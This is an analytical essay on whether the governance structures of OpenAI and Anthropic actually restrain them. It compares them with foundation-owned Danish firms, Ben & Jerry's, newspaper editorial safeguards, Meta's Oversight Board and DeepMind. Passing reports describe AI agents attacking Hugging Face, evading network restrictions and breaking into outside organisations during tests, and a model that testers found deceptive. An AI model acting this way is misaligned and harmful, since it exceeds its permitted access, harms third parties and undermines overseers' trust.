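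OpenAI's postponed listing is even harder to count as a sacrifice. Altman said the company would not race to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. Markets were also falling that autumn, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* notes that other companies were postponing listings. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025 and needs a great deal of money, but private investors were still supplying it. Staying private protects OpenAI from shareholders' impatience, but it also gives outsiders less information because the company avoids the disclosures that a listing requires.

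Less is known about the training pauses. OpenAI announced the first on 18 August, about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It announced another in September after an agent got around its network restrictions, and InfoCity reports that this one did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and said on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. None of these announcements gives enough detail to work out what the delay cost.

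Anthropic gave up the most when it refused the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute records that the company forfeited a contract because it would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then labelled it a national security risk and barred it as a supplier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. But Anthropic's limits may restrict less than they seem to. When Amodei was later asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

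Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic a lot as well. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to Tech Trenches' critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot confirm this estimate, but more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a four-month delay is expensive for the company.

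On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a more capable one, except for safety research.

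Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed a new base model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger accepts that the delay happened. That is a fair reading, and it means the public is relying on a law written for investors.

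### Where were the guardians?

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was an obvious occasion for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to use its veto, but the press accounts name company officials and do not mention the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit but called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

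Public silence is weak evidence here. The committee might have advised against the release in private, or managers might have dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse. A veto can have an effect without being used, and English kings presumably did not make some demands because they knew Parliament would reject them. But an outsider cannot distinguish a committee strong enough that managers anticipate its objections from one that never objects. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little.

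It is unclear who at Anthropic would have the final say over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires such a decision to go to the board. He called the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and liberal distrust rules out gambles of that kind.

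The only public case of a guardian body overriding managers at either company is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023, which did not concern a particular product. The clearest case of an outsider stopping a model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, days after its public release. The department cited national security, which is not the same as the interests of everyone a model might harm. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

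### Do developers with guardians score better?

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison of nine developers. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

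One of the six areas, governance, includes a judgement of each company's legal structure, so the Institute gives credit for a structure before anyone knows whether it works. The last column of the table leaves governance out and averages the numerical values of the published letter grades for the other five areas. These averages are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

| Developer | Structure meant to restrain it | Overall score | Governance grade | Average of the other five areas |
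|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust, public benefit corporation | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control, public benefit corporation | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | None | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | None known | 0.88 | F | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 | D- | 0.7 |
| xAI | None since 2024 | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 | F | 0.3 |
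| Mistral | None known | 0.33 | F | 0.1 |

The two developers with guardians rank first and second, but without the governance grade OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of an ordinary company. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The same three companies led the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered, with grades of C+ or C, and OpenAI has since slipped from C+ to C.

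The index has limits that its compilers admit. They cannot check what companies tell them, so a developer that publishes a lot may outscore an equally careful but secretive one. Their evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and nearly all the pauses. The Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so companies that reject that view lose credit.

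### Why two companies cannot settle the question

If structure had nothing to do with the ratings, the two developers with guardians would have had a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places among the nine companies. That is low enough to suggest a connection, but it doesn't show that the structures caused the higher scores.

People who worry about AI's dangers are more likely to set up a trust and to run careful safety tests, so their worry could explain both. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took many of its concerns with them. Nationality and wealth also matter. The four highest scorers are all large American developers, and two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored that high without guardians.

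Comparing each company with its own past does not show much about the effect of these structures. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and held Mythos back before the trust's directors had a majority, and it paused some training afterwards. But it also dropped its pledge before that majority and has not restored it since. OpenAI paused more often after its 2025 restructuring than before, but by then its models were more capable and had attacked another company. Isolating the structure's effect would require seeing a similar company without guardians face the same incident. Meta's delay is the closest available case, but ETV Bharat's September 2026 report gives few details beyond Zuckerberg's reference to safety and security.

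### What else could explain the restraint?

Security incidents are the explanation that best fits the timing of the training pauses. Each pause came within weeks of a company discovering or disclosing that its agents had accessed systems they should not have. But incidents do not explain why Anthropic held Mythos back or refused the Pentagon, and they reveal little about who inside a company insisted on a response.

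Legal exposure was growing over the same months. California's attorney general opened his investigation of OpenAI in September, the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Releasing a model that OpenAI's own testers had found deceptive would have given him useful evidence, though no one at the company has offered this as a reason, so it remains an inference. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quoted its warning that developing models faster than it can safeguard them could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Directors of an ordinary company would have these worries too, so these worries could produce a pause without any guardian.

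Staff pressure has had less visible effect. Leike left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the leading developers were not doing enough to manage the risk. Neither departure led to a known change of policy. Job candidates can also influence companies, however. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for talent gives developers a reason to show restraint.

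Reputation works similarly with customers and investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the press reported its delayed training run. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't measure how investors judged the delay, though it does suggest that they did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. But like Montaigne's princes, a company protecting its reputation has a reason to be careful only where people can see it, and only while that is profitable.

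The remaining explanation is the managers' own judgement. It fits nearly every row of the table, but it would fit the opposite decisions equally well. Managers did announce and defend these choices, though, often with specific explanations. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes strict filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were costly, but thinks that circumstances the public could not see forced the company to make several of them.

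A structure could still have influenced the managers' judgement. Directors chosen by the trust may have pressed for caution in unreported meetings, and public benefit status may have made managers less afraid of shareholders. These are reasonable guesses, but until evidence supports them, a liberal of fear would have to attribute the restraint of 2026 to the managers' goodwill, helped by lawsuits and bad publicity.

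### A pledge and a prospectus

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made the broadest promise in the record, with no condition about rivals. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and under human control. He added that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times.

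The company had been more guarded with investors, warning in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who do not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. He expects it to admit outside evaluators but to do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also noted that the company's plan depends on using its models to build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

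That matches what Amodei proposed in September, when he called on the whole industry to slow down. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, pointed out that only one of his three steps, giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, was a commitment, and that the other two were requests to everyone else. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and it released two more models ten days before the listing.

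The pledge and the prospectus can both be true if "pace" means taking care over each model while keeping up with competitors overall, but then the listing-day promise is much weaker than it sounds. On the stronger reading, Anthropic would hold back even while a rival pulled ahead, which is the commitment it removed in February. Outsiders cannot tell from the promise which reading is right. It does not specify what danger would trigger a delay or give anyone but Anthropic the right to decide when a model is ready.

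Restraint is also becoming more expensive for Anthropic. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is 89 per cent of the roughly $79.4 billion it expected from its public offering. Anthropic had large cash reserves before the listing, so it could afford a long pause in the near term, and Amodei said that its stronger finances would strengthen its resolve. But it must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the computers, and it depends on new models for most of the revenue that will cover them.

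## What do mission-protected companies outside AI show?

Two AI companies with a few years of history are too little evidence to show whether these structures work, but other industries have used similar arrangements for much longer. Some are more than a century old, and in several cases the owners wanted to get out of them.

### Danish companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business or controls its votes. It has no members or shareholders, and its directors usually choose their own successors. J. C. Jacobsen, founder of the Carlsberg brewery, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and later left it the brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28 per cent of its shares and 77 per cent of the votes. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations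 in Denmark, about 400 of which matter economically because they own companies. Together these foundations account for about a tenth of Danish private business. Industrial foundations are rare in the United States, where tax rules adopted in 1969 nearly eliminated them.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found it striking that so many successful companies had long been under the complete control of boards that choose their own members. Economists would expect such companies to do badly, because nobody can take them over and no owner stands to get rich by monitoring the managers.

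*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owners for longer, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive. The evidence on financial performance is mixed. Among companies listed in Copenhagen between 1996 and 1999, foundation-controlled companies did no worse for their shareholders than the rest. In Germany, foundation-owned firms earned slightly less than matched firms.

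The evidence that foundation-owned companies are stable is stronger than the evidence on what causes that stability. A founder can only give away a company that has already succeeded, so foundations start with healthier businesses than average. Their charters also require them to keep the company and ensure its survival, which partly explains why they own it for so long. Foundations have also funded some of the research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added a missing acknowledgement of grants from nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's. This funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent replication would be useful.

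Hansmann and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when there was more "managerial distance" between the company and its foundation. This is roughly how separate the two are, for example in having different people on their boards. OpenAI has very little managerial distance, because nine of its Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured success by profit, so their finding suggests that separation helps a foundation supervise a business. It doesn't show whether separation also helps a foundation protect outsiders.

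A founder who sets up a foundation in Denmark gives up the assets for good. A state agency, the Danish Business Authority, acts as an outside enforcer for foundations that own businesses. A foundation's board needs official consent to change its charter or to make an extraordinary deal that might endanger its purpose. The agency can dismiss directors who seriously neglect their duties. It checks whether directors have followed the law and the charter, but leaves business judgement to them.

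Commercial pressure has weakened these protections without removing them. Carlsberg's charter once required its foundation to own a majority of the company's shares. In 2007 the foundation obtained a change that let it keep control with a majority of the votes and a much smaller holding. The brewer then issued new shares to help pay for its part of Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival. The foundation thus gave up a rule that limited growth when growth became attractive, as OpenAI did with its profit cap, but it kept control.

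Novo Nordisk's foundation has shown that such control is real. In October 2025, when the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation disagreed with the company's directors about how to renew the board. The chairman and six other directors said they would leave, and the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, replaced him as the company's chairman. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation won, and it did not have to persuade the staff. It was also trying to make the company more competitive, so staff and investors had less reason to resist.

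### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Unlike the Danish foundations, which control the companies they protect, the independent board at Ben & Jerry's has had to defend a social mission inside a company that someone else owns. The Vermont ice cream maker had long campaigned on political causes when Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought it in 2000. Co-founder Ben Cohen had backed a rival buy-out with Anita Roddick of the Body Shop, but The Independent reported that the directors rejected it, leaving Unilever free to offer $43.60 a share.

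In an unusual merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's, Unilever gave a mostly independent board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The independent directors would choose their own successors and could block the chief executive's decisions on new products and marketing. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the independent directors, quotes him and sets out their side of the dispute.

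The arrangement seems to have worked for two decades. The directors say they kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These decisions cost Unilever money, but not much for a multinational.

In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board voted to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand rights there to Avi Zinger, the local licensee, without the board's consent, and the board sued in July 2022. TRENDS MENA reported that a federal judge refused to block sales in the settlements. The two sides settled that December, with Unilever promising to respect the board's authority and to make charitable payments, including $20 million for a trading group that works with Palestinian farmers.

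In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing the company over Gaza (Afanasieva, 2024, *Ben & Jerry's sues parent Unilever for muzzling it over Gaza*). In their brief, they allege that Unilever blocked four statements about the war and a post for Donald Trump's inauguration, then moved to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. The defendants answered that the parent company has final authority and that the social mission must be nonpartisan (BakeryandSnacks, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*).

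Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within days Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve as a Ben & Jerry's director, including a retroactive nine-year limit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), the limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

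The 2000 agreement prohibited removing independent directors. Magnum declared the directors ineligible and did not call this removal, but the directors argue that it was. Magnum says the changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. According to the same report, the charitable foundation joined the suit because Magnum had stopped funding it, though Magnum said it would continue the funding. Unilever had given the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years, and a charity with one large donor is easy to pressure.

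On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that he let the disputes over payments and the board's governance continue, so Magnum may still lose on the removals.

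The arrangement depended on whether the independent board could enforce the merger agreement in court. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the agreement, but the board was not. The directors had warned the judge that if they could not sue in the company's name, only Unilever or a chief executive it appointed could do so, and Unilever would have to sue itself. The agreement gave the board duties, vetoes and a permanent existence, but it did not clearly give the board a right to sue, and 26 years later the directors lost on that point.

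Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors that month, Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. The company says its activism continues. A spokesman told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026) that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting, and its latest campaign uses the slogan "Fudge Fascism". If so, part of the mission has continued without the people appointed to protect it, perhaps because customers like it, but Magnum can now decide how much of it to keep.

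Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield have been discussing a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that the company was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Cohen said he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell.

### Editors at two newspapers

Newspapers have a similar problem, because their owners want influence while their readers want honest reporting. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, the British government let the sale go ahead without an inquiry by the competition authorities, on condition that independent national directors approve the appointment or dismissal of editors and that editors control their papers' content. Breaking these conditions was a criminal offence, so on paper the enforcement was stronger than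 at any AI company.

Harold Evans lasted about a year as editor of The Times. Murdoch asked him to resign in March 1982, and Evans did so after resisting for several days, so the directors never had to vote on a dismissal. In *Good Times, Bad Times*, his book on the affair, Evans argued that such guarantees could not protect an editor from a proprietor who made the job impossible.

The directors sometimes used their power. In 2013 they delayed John Witherow's appointment as editor of The Times for months because they worried that the owner was merging the two papers. Witherow served as acting editor until they approved him. The government never prosecuted anyone for breaking the conditions, and in 2022 it released the company from them at the company's request.

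Murdoch's News Corporation made a similar promise when it bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, was worried about the paper's independence, so the two sides agreed on a special committee of five outsiders who would have to approve the hiring or firing of the paper's top editors. News Corporation paid the members.

The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. The committee learned of his resignation only when it was effectively settled. It complained publicly that the company should have involved it earlier, then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson. Brauchli had accepted a financial settlement and did not ask the committee for help, so the committee could do little.

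In both cases the guardians could refuse a dismissal, but the owner got the result he wanted through a resignation. Magnum did something similar when it disqualified directors it had no right to remove. A veto over one formal act is weak if the owner can get the same result another way, and the person under pressure is often the only one who can warn others.

### Meta's Oversight Board and DeepMind

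In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which decides whether the company was right to remove or leave up particular posts. Meta added $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, and Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a decision. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem the Ben & Jerry's foundation had.

Meta agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but treats the board's policy recommendations as advice. The board has sometimes challenged the company. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but criticised Meta for making it indefinite and told it to settle on a proper penalty. Meta then set a term of two years. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board first. The trust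 that funds the board protects its members' pay, but Meta still writes the rules they apply.

Of these cases, DeepMind is the most similar to the AI developers, and its protection never took effect. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014, and DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board and limits on military use. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and the managers told staff that the talks were over.

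By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It relied on funding from Google's parent company, which had forgiven about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The founders had been in the best position to bargain before the sale, when they could still have refused or gone to another buyer. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

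### Who could enforce the arrangements, and who paid?

| Arrangement | Who could enforce it | Who paid for the guardians | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish industrial foundations | A state agency, and the foundations through their own votes | The foundations, from their companies' dividends | Mostly lasted, in some cases for over a century |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | The owner, on most points, under the 2026 ruling | The owner | Held for about two decades, then lost most of its members |
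| Times national directors | The government | The owner | Editor left within about a year; government ended the conditions in 2022 |
| Wall Street Journal committee | The committee, mainly by public protest | The owner | Editor left within months |
| Oversight Board | Trustees for the money, nobody for Meta's policies | Meta, in advance | Rulings continued; Meta changed major policies without it |
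| DeepMind's independence | Nobody | Google | Never took effect |

The arrangements that lasted best gave voting control to the people charged with protecting the mission. A Danish foundation can replace its company's directors if it disagrees with them, whereas at Ben & Jerry's the owner replaced the mission's guardians. A separate income also helped, because nobody could threaten the Danish foundations' budgets during a dispute. But Meta bypassed its Oversight Board even though the board's funding was guaranteed, so income mattered less than authority.

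Public enforcement helped only where the enforcer had a continuing role. The Danish agency routinely supervises foundations. British ministers could use criminal sanctions but had little to gain from a fight with the owner of several national newspapers. California's attorney general falls between the two because he meets regularly with OpenAI but must also consider the state budget.

This evidence comes from a small number of famous cases. The press covers disputes but misses the times a board quietly talks its owner out of something. The Danish companies also have every helpful feature at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributes.

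Of the AI structures, OpenAI's Foundation is closest to the Danish model, since it appoints the company's directors, owns a large stake and answers to public officials. Anthropic's trust also has voting power, unlike the newspapers' committees, but its share pays no dividends and no public agency supervises it. The Ben & Jerry's case suggests also checking who may write the eligibility rules for guardians and directors in both companies' documents, since a ban on dismissal offers little protection if managers can change those rules.

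### Why the comparison is imperfect

The Danish foundations have succeeded at keeping companies going. Thomsen writes that they combine business ownership with philanthropy but give priority to the business. That makes the guardian's task easier, because most of what is good for the company is good for the foundation. Foundation ownership does not by itself protect customers or strangers. Denmark's Augustinus Foundation, for example, has long been a leading owner of Scandinavian Tobacco Group, which makes cigars and pipe tobacco. A guardian of AI safety would sometimes have to act against the company's growth, and the Danish record contains few examples of that.

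The AI developers also need far more money. Foundation-owned companies tend to borrow little, whereas Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases. Even the Danish brewer Carlsberg had to loosen its founder's terms to pay for one large acquisition. An AI developer that financed itself as cautiously as foundation-owned companies do would probably be much smaller and might not be at the frontier.

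Mistakes are also harder to repair at an AI company. If an owner blocks an ice cream company's statement, the company can publish it later, and a newspaper that loses a good editor can hire another. The Ben & Jerry's lawsuit had run for nearly two years before the judge decided who could bring most of the claims. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm happens within hours, and a ruling two years later that the guardians should have been able to stop it would do little for the patients.

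## Can restraint that a company chooses for itself ever be enough for a liberal?

Danish foundations have held power over the companies they own for more than a century. A liberal might still refuse to accept any such arrangement from an AI developer that set it up for itself, and there is a short argument for refusing:

1. Liberal distrust gives no credit to a power-holder's intentions.
2. Assurance therefore requires a check that the power-holder cannot remove.
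3. A company that binds itself writes the check, chooses the people who apply it, or can amend it.
4. A self-binding company therefore gives no assurance.

If the argument works, the terms of the companies' charters don't matter, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust would give the public no more assurance than xAI's abandoned public benefit status did.

### Does the argument work?

The claim about intentions is the safest, for the reasons Shklar and Madison gave, but it only rules out relying on good intentions to last. Suppose a founder sincerely wants to be restrained and gives a veto to someone he cannot dismiss. Ten years later he may have grown greedy or left, but the veto is still there. An outsider who counts on it is trusting a legal right, even though that right exists because of the founder's goodwill.

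It is reasonable for a liberal to ask that a power-holder be unable to remove a check on its own at the moment the check becomes inconvenient. Asking for a check that the power-holder cannot remove at all is too strong. Americans can amend their constitution, and a government can abolish a regulator it created, so a liberal who insisted on an irremovable check would have to reject every state there has ever been, including the constitutional governments that Shklar defended.

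The claim about self-binding companies treats three different powers as one. The first is writing a rule, which does not give the writer the power to repeal it, just as drafting a contract does not give a signatory the right to cancel it. The second is choosing the people who apply the rule. This is more worrying, but US presidents choose federal judges and still lose cases before them, because presidents cannot dismiss judges. The third is being able to amend the rule or replace the people who apply it at will, and a restraint fails if the restrained party has this power.

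The argument therefore succeeds against rules that managers can change by themselves, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. It fails against OpenAI's memorandum with California, which the Foundation cannot end without the attorney general's consent, though most of the Foundation's powers depend on shares it could still give up. Anthropic's trust is a harder case because the company cannot dismiss the trustees, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the founders have most of the votes on general matters.

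### Constitutions and the people who wrote them

Defenders of self-binding can point out that future rulers have often written the rules they would rule under. George Washington presided over the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, Madison was one of its leading members, and both later became president. Few people would conclude from this that the Constitution gave Americans no protection. Hall reads Shklar's liberalism as calling for this kind of self-restraint from the powerful. He calls it counterintuitive, because it serves people's long-term ends at the expense of their immediate desires, and thinks people have had to learn it, often painfully, since Europe's wars of religion.

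But elected state conventions had to ratify the framers' draft, and several asked for amendments that became the Bill of Rights. Voters could later remove presidents who disappointed them. And as Elster came to think, constitutions mostly bind people who did not write them.

The Constitution did least for people who had no part in making it. It prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and enslaved people had no vote on ratifying it. Ashenden and Hess (2020), in *Republican Elements in the Liberalism of Fear*, explain that Shklar thought a fight for freedom, and for the right to have rights at all, had shaped American democracy. It was largely a fight by excluded people against those in charge.

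The comparison with constitutions therefore supports OpenAI's case more than Anthropic's. In 2025, two attorneys general played something like the role of the state ratifying conventions, since they could obstruct OpenAI's plan and required changes before letting it proceed. No public official had a similar say over Anthropic's trust.

### How many hands does it take?

Assurance can also come in degrees if domination does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists generally agree that it does, and that someone can be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. Requiring many people's consent for an override is a real obstacle, though not an absolute one. Stokel-Walker calls changing Anthropic's structure "wickedly tricky" because several parties would have to agree.

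But requiring more people to agree makes an override harder only if those people might disagree with each other. Any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can direct the votes of the Class F share. Suppose each founder had a one in five chance of wanting to use those votes against the trust. If they decided independently, the chance that at least four would want to is about 3 per cent. If they always agreed, it would be 20 per cent, the same as for a single founder. These figures are invented, but the seven have been so united that the real risk is probably closer to the case where they always agree. Similarly, requiring the consent of both of OpenAI's boards adds little when nine people sit on both.

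Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated how well six arrangements for governing AI protect people from domination, based on whether those affected could effectively contest decisions. The possible ratings were strong, adequate, strained and failing, and no arrangement was rated strong. US regulation of medical AI was adequate, the European Union's AI Act was strained, and AI developers' voluntary safety commitments were failing. A liberal who accepted only a strong rating would therefore have to reject public regulation too, but the developers' own promises still came last. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's judgements, and the developer commitments he rated were safety policies, which are easier to change than a charter.

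### Who gets a share of the divided power?

Defenders can also appeal to Shklar's call to keep dividing power. They can argue that a company whose power is split among founders, trustees, investors and staff has done some of what she asked, no matter who arranged the split. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft overcame OpenAI's board in 2023, and the trust's directors at Anthropic can block some decisions.

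In Madison's design, however, elections were the main control on officials, and dividing power among them was an extra precaution. The AI companies have adopted a version of the precaution but have no equivalent of elections. None of their founders, trustees, investors or staff has to answer to the people a dangerous model might hurt.

People outside the company might also make different choices. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. The resulting principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri, a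 law professor at Peking University, complains that the much longer document Anthropic published in 2026 did not mention the experiment. The sample does not represent everyone who uses Claude, but the result counts against the assumption that thoughtful insiders will choose what outsiders would.

The structures also screen guardians for greed more than for zeal or ambition. Anthropic's trustees may have no financial stake, but nothing in the published terms requires them to doubt that Anthropic ought to be at the frontier. A trustee who believed the world would be safer if Anthropic got there first would have little reason to slow it down. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, which stops them from trading safety for profit, but a director convinced that faster progress would save lives could still approve a risky model with a clear conscience.

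### Protection from investors can free the founders

OpenAI and Anthropic both present protection from investors as a safeguard, and it does remove one source of pressure to move faster. But investors are also among the few people who can get rid of a chief executive. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita concluded from OpenAI's crisis that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". Founders have a reason to prefer constraints on investors, because those leave founders with more power.

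Anthropic's Class F share lets the founders give their stock away without handing control to investors, which is a good public reason for it, but it also benefits the founders by keeping them in charge. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration contributed to the decision to create it. Protection from investors does more for the public if guardians gain the power that investors lose. At OpenAI, the Foundation gained most of that power, though the people who run the Foundation also govern the company. At Anthropic, much of it went to the founders.

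In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) consider the subject from the investors' side. They praise Anthropic for including a "kill switch", their name for the failsafe vote that lets shareholders end the trust. They expect the switch to deter trustees from acting recklessly, and think any company that appoints guardians in future should have one.

The same switch is a weakness for people outside the company, because those who hold it might profit from using it. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before the founders acquired their 50.1 per cent of the votes. If those votes count towards the supermajority, the switch may now deter trustees from opposing the founders more than it deters them from harming investors.

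### The benevolent master

Philip Pettit would object to a company's restraint if the company could end it whenever it liked, even when nobody expected the restraint to fail. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced the example of the kind master to the Romans, who thought that having any master made a person unfree.

In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University, Pettit (2026) argues that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination requires only the power to interfere more or less at will. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Pettit would call this latitude and not liberty, because the worker can say anything but only with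 the employer's permission.

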